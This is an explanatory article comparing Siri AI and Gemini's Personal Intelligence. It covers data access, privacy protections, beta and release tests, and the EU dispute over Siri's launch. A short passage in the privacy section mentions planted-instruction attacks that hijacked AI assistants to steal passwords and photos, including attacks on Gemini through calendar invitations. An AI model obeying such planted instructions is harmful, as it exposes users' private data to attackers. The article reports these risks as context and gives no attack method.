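| Training | Google may use questions, answers, excerpts and inferences, subject to the user's settings | Apple excludes users' private data and interactions |
| Human review | Reviewers read some chats | Only recordings from users who opt in |
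| Advertising | Search may use connected data to personalize ads | None |
| Devices | Web browsers, Android phones, iPhones, Android Auto | iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, iPhone 16 or later; iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, and a few others; Vision Pro; recent Apple Watches |
| Languages | Every language the Gemini app supports; 98 in AI Mode | English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish |
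| Countries | Gemini app: most, but not the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria | Most, but not China, and not on iPhones or iPads in the EU |
| Price | Free; paid plans raise the limits | Free on a supported device; most iCloud+ plans raise the limits |

Google has the more cautious default. Since early 2025, Apple has turned on Apple Intelligence by default on supported devices, and according to *Siri AI Hands On*, users who aren't interested in Siri AI can turn it off in their settings. Many people will therefore have an index of their messages that they didn't choose to create, though it stays on the device.

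### What each assistant can reach

The difference in data comes from what each company makes. People use Google's services through its servers, so Google already had their mail, searches and viewing history. Apple makes the phone, so its software can read what the phone stores and displays. Apple's iMessage texts are end-to-end encrypted, so normally only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. Google can't collect these texts on its servers for Gemini to search, but an index on the iPhone can include them.

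Google's approach is more convenient in other ways. A Gemini user who buys a new phone can sign in and immediately ask about an email from 2015. Siri has to index the device first. *Siri AI Hands On* reports that this took a little over a week on one iPhone running the beta. Apple also doesn't list any source comparable to a decade of Google searches or YouTube viewing.

An iPhone owner can use both Gemini and Siri, which may use some of the same data. If they read their Gmail in Apple's Mail app, both assistants may find the same hotel booking. Google has that email whichever assistant they ask.

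Three requests show where the difference matters.

| Request | What Siri AI can use | What Gemini can use |
|---|---|---|
| "Where did Sam say we should eat?" (Sam sent a text) | The text itself | On Android, a connection to the Messages app; on an iPhone, nothing unless the tip is also in a connected app |
| "Plan a trip like our last few" | Bookings in Mail, and photos | Bookings in Gmail, photos, saved places, past searches and YouTube history |
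| "Put this in my calendar" (an invitation is on the screen) | The screen and the calendar | On Android, the screen and the calendar; on an iPhone, only what the user shares with the app |

Siri is better placed to find the restaurant Sam recommended, since finding a recommendation in a message is one of Apple's own examples for Siri. If Sam had sent it in another messaging app, Siri could find it only if the developer had connected that app to Spotlight, Apple's on-device search.

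Gemini has more information than Siri for planning the trip. Both assistants can find the family's past hotels, but Gemini may also see that the family looked up hiking trails before each holiday, which helps it choose somewhere new. The extra information also gives it more chances to misread the family's tastes.

For the calendar request, Siri can read the screen on an iPhone, and Gemini can read it on an Android phone. In *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, Singh (2026) describes Gemini combining what it reads on a Pixel's screen with Personal Intelligence, then reserving a slot in Google Calendar.

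### Who can see a request

When a user asks Gemini for a hotel confirmation number, Google's servers find the email and generate the answer. Google then normally saves the chat, for 18 months by default. A human reviewer may read it, and Google may train on it unless the user has opted out.

With Siri, the phone can answer from its own index without sending the email anywhere. Tasks too hard for the phone go to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple designed to keep no data after answering. The conversation stays in the Siri app, which syncs it across the user's devices through iCloud. Apple says it does this "privately" but doesn't say whether Apple could read the history.

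Google's users have to rely on its settings and promises. They can disconnect Gmail, but they can't check how often Google's filters miss a name before a chat becomes training data. Courts and regulators can punish Google if it breaks its promises, but Google can also change them, as it did in October when it added the advertising exception.

Apple relies more than Google on technology that outsiders can inspect. It publishes the software that runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers, and says outside experts can "verify this privacy promise at any time". Outsiders cannot check Google's system in a similar way.

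Apple's protection has limits too. Few people have the skill to inspect the software, so most users have to trust those who do. Apple doesn't publish most of the code on the phone. Private Cloud Compute protects a request while a server handles it, but not everything the user stores with Apple. Apple can decrypt most people's iCloud photos and backups unless they turn on the Advanced Data Protection setting, and it can decrypt iCloud email even then.

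Neither company's safeguards stop a thief with an unlocked phone, or prevent an assistant from repeating something that a friend wrote in confidence.

Planted instructions are also a risk for both assistants. Apple warns in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that researchers have hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It was arguing against giving rival assistants access to the iPhone, but Siri AI also reads messages from strangers and can act inside apps. Private Cloud Compute would not prevent such an attack, because the hijacked assistant would use data it already had permission to read.

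### Does Google receive Siri users' data?

Google's data centers process the hardest Siri requests, but Apple says Google can't read them. The servers process these requests in encrypted memory, and Apple promises that personal data is not accessible to "Apple or anyone else". If the protection works, Google can't train on a Siri user's questions or use them to choose ads. Siri also gets facts about the world from Apple's own service, so asking it a question does not add a search to the user's Google history.

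This promise is harder to guarantee when Google houses the servers. Some of the best attacks on this kind of encryption require physical access to the server, which Google has. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted secret keys from such servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Apple's extra checks on these machines should make an attack harder to carry out unnoticed. If Google attacked the servers, it would also risk its contract with Apple and the trust of its other cloud customers.

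Users won't normally notice when a request goes to Google's data centers. TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* (2026) points out that Siri chooses among several models without showing their names.

### Tests of the beta

The most detailed comparison is Android Authority's *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (2026), from mid-June. The tester used the first developer beta, three months before Apple released Siri AI to the public.

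| Task | Siri AI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Find a restaurant tip in a text, check the opening hours and arrange lunch | Succeeded on the first try | Found the hours but not the text, nor a test invitation sent by email |
| Plan the tester's day | Used emails and the lunch conversation, and pointed out overdue work tasks | Found nothing in the connected inbox |
| Summarize an email on the screen | Gave a short, correct summary | Gave a longer one with much the same content |
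| Write about the band Gorillaz in the tester's style | Caught some of the rhythm but sounded clinical | Came closer |
| Follow a spoken conversation with sudden changes of subject | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Make a picture of the tester in Tokyo | Poorer likeness, in front of an office block | Better likeness |
| Continue a conversation on another device | Worked on an iPad | Worked in a browser on a MacBook |

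Siri won both tasks that depended on finding recent personal information. The first task favored Siri because the tip was in a text message, but Gemini should have been able to find the email invitation in the second. It failed after several attempts, and it also found nothing in the inbox for the daily plan. These failures suggest a faulty Gmail connection more than poor reasoning, since other reviewers had found that Gemini could use their email. Android Authority does not say what went wrong.

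Gemini had an advantage on the writing task because the tester had years of work in Google's apps for it to imitate. Gemini and Siri were about equal on general tasks, except that Gemini made better pictures.

Stuff's *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and Google Gemini* put the same ten questions to both assistants and printed the answers. The questions included logic puzzles, a request for a poem about Wi-Fi, and who won the 2034 World Cup, which both answered had not taken place. Both solved all the puzzles. Siri's answers were shorter. It gave the New York subway fare as $2.90, although the fare had risen to $3.00 in January, while Gemini gave the correct fare.

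None of those questions tested the use of personal data, but one shows how it could help. Asked about the weather for a flight from London to Sydney, Gemini refused to guess whether the user meant the Sydney in Australia or the one in Canada. Siri gave a forecast for Australia and noted that there was another Sydney. If the trip had been real, either assistant could have identified the right city by finding the user's ticket.

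TechRadar's writer often gave both assistants the same prompts over the summer but didn't report the results task by task. He came to prefer Siri because it worked the same way everywhere on the iPhone and never made him choose a model. He thought people who use AI for harder work, such as coding, would still want to choose one.

Some of Siri's personal answers required more than a simple lookup. In *We Tried The New Siri Beta*, Wirth (2026) asked what his Japanese homework was, and Siri found it by translating his conversation with his tutor. Siri also recognized a keyboard in his photos and used them to estimate when he had bought it. He reported plenty of misunderstandings and bugs, and he did not try the same requests with Gemini.

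### Tests since the release

There is much less evidence about the released version. Singh's article from 10 October compares daily use of both assistants in India but gives no scores. When he asked Gemini to add a task to TickTick, the to-do app he has used for years, it put the task in Google Tasks without asking. Siri could add and manage TickTick tasks without him naming the app each time, and it could put groceries in his cart on Blinkit, an Indian delivery service.

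This test measures which apps the assistants can control more than what they know about a person. The results also depend on the country. Singh notes that in North America, Gemini works with services such as Instacart and Zillow, which he doesn't use in India. Apple's team in India had worked with local developers to support Siri. Gemini rarely disappointed him within Google's own apps.

Viticci (2026) used the beta all summer before publishing his review, *iOS and iPadOS 27*, with the September release. He called Siri AI "a breath of fresh air" but found its models worse than the competition, and he would not use it in place of ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual question. He thinks Siri's advantage is that it is built into the device, has information about its owner and works with the apps the owner already uses.

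All these tests took place before Gemini 4 reached the Gemini app on 13 October, and Apple has also updated Siri AI since the tests. None included enough personal questions to estimate an error rate for either assistant.

### Was Apple right to wait?

Google launched Personal Intelligence exactly eight months before Apple released Siri AI. Google's case for launching early is that an assistant for personal data has to learn from real inboxes, which differ in ways a laboratory can't fully reproduce. Google first offered the feature to paying adults in one country, warned them about mistakes and asked them to report bad answers. By the time Siri AI came out, Google had extended it to free users in most of the world. But Google has published no figures showing that the answers improved.

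That approach caused some problems for early users. Reviewers described getting the wrong flights and suggestions of shops that had closed, and some users connected their email to Search under a privacy policy that Google later changed.

Apple's case for the delay rests on reliability and privacy. If its first version was as unreliable as the leaked figures suggest, releasing it could have put people off using Siri for anything important. Privacy explains less of the delay, because Apple had already introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. Apple waited mainly because its software did not work well enough, and it needed Google's help to fix that.

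Bhutani (2026), in *The iPhone 18 Pro is the antithesis to Android’s AI era*, concedes that Apple's features may be less advanced but prefers features that run on the phone and that he can ignore. He complains that Google is relying more on the cloud. Pixel Screenshots, which helps people search their screenshots, launched as an on-device feature but now also uses Google's servers, and Magic Cue, which makes suggestions based on a person's apps, has added cloud processing too.

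Apple also needs servers for difficult requests, so the contrast is only partial. Bhutani admits that Siri AI can do fairly little without an internet connection, though Gemini can do even less. Servers cost money. Apple plans to limit more of its AI features and charge for extra use, and a test version of iOS 27.3 released in November added daily limits for Siri AI, according to MacRumors (2026).

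Apple was probably right to hold back the first version but should not have advertised it. The advertising led to the $250 million settlement, from which lawyers expect claimants to receive at least $61 per iPhone, MacRumors reported. Google's early release was reasonable because people had to switch the feature on, but Google should have asked them again before using their connected data for ads. It is unclear whether Apple's extra months produced a more accurate assistant, because neither company publishes an error rate and Apple still calls Siri AI a beta.

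### Why Europeans can't use Siri AI on an iPhone

Apple has kept Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU because of a dispute over how soon rival assistants must get the same access. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, which requires it to let competitors use its devices' features on equal terms. In June, Apple said regulators would make it give any assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. A rival could then read and send messages or make purchases without the user's continuing oversight.

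Apple proposed a go-between called Trusted System Agent that would let other assistants use the same features more safely. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months, but the European Commission refused.

The Commission disputes Apple's account. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" because nothing in the law stops the company from launching new products. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), he described the plan as a request for an 18-month exemption, during which other AI agents would not have an equal chance with iPhone users.

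Both accounts agree that Apple wanted to release Siri AI before its rivals had full access. Michael Tsai's blog (2026) argues that Apple had not yet built Trusted System Agent and was only promising to open up later. It notes that Apple's own App Store does not approve apps that break its rules, even if their developers promise to comply later.

The attacks on Gemini through calendar invitations showed that Apple's security concern is real. But Apple weakens its argument by choosing to offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs, whose owners can already let other companies' software read their files and control their apps. Apple could reply that phones hold more sensitive data and that Mac owners grant this access themselves, one program at a time.

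Apple's first announcements also contradicted each other about the Apple Watch. The Apple press release on Siri AI said EU users would get Siri AI on the watch, while the Apple statement on the delay said they would not. The statement is probably right, because it explains that the watch must be paired with an iPhone that has Siri AI.

Siri AI's exclusion covers only the 27 EU countries, so someone in London can use it on an iPhone, though they can't use Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app. Someone in Paris can use neither, even though Siri AI has supported French since October.

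Relations seem to have improved since June. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, held constructive talks with the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, according to iClarified's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU* (2026). In the fall, Apple again described its work with the EU as constructive. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) reported on 2 November that a German journalist had heard at an Apple event that the prospects were better than Apple's official wording suggested.

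mobiFlip suspects that Apple blamed the EU partly because Siri AI was unfinished and lacked languages such as German. That doesn't explain why Apple withheld the English version from Ireland while releasing it in the United Kingdom. The site guesses that Siri AI will reach EU iPhones with iOS 27.5 in spring 2027, but Apple has not announced a date.
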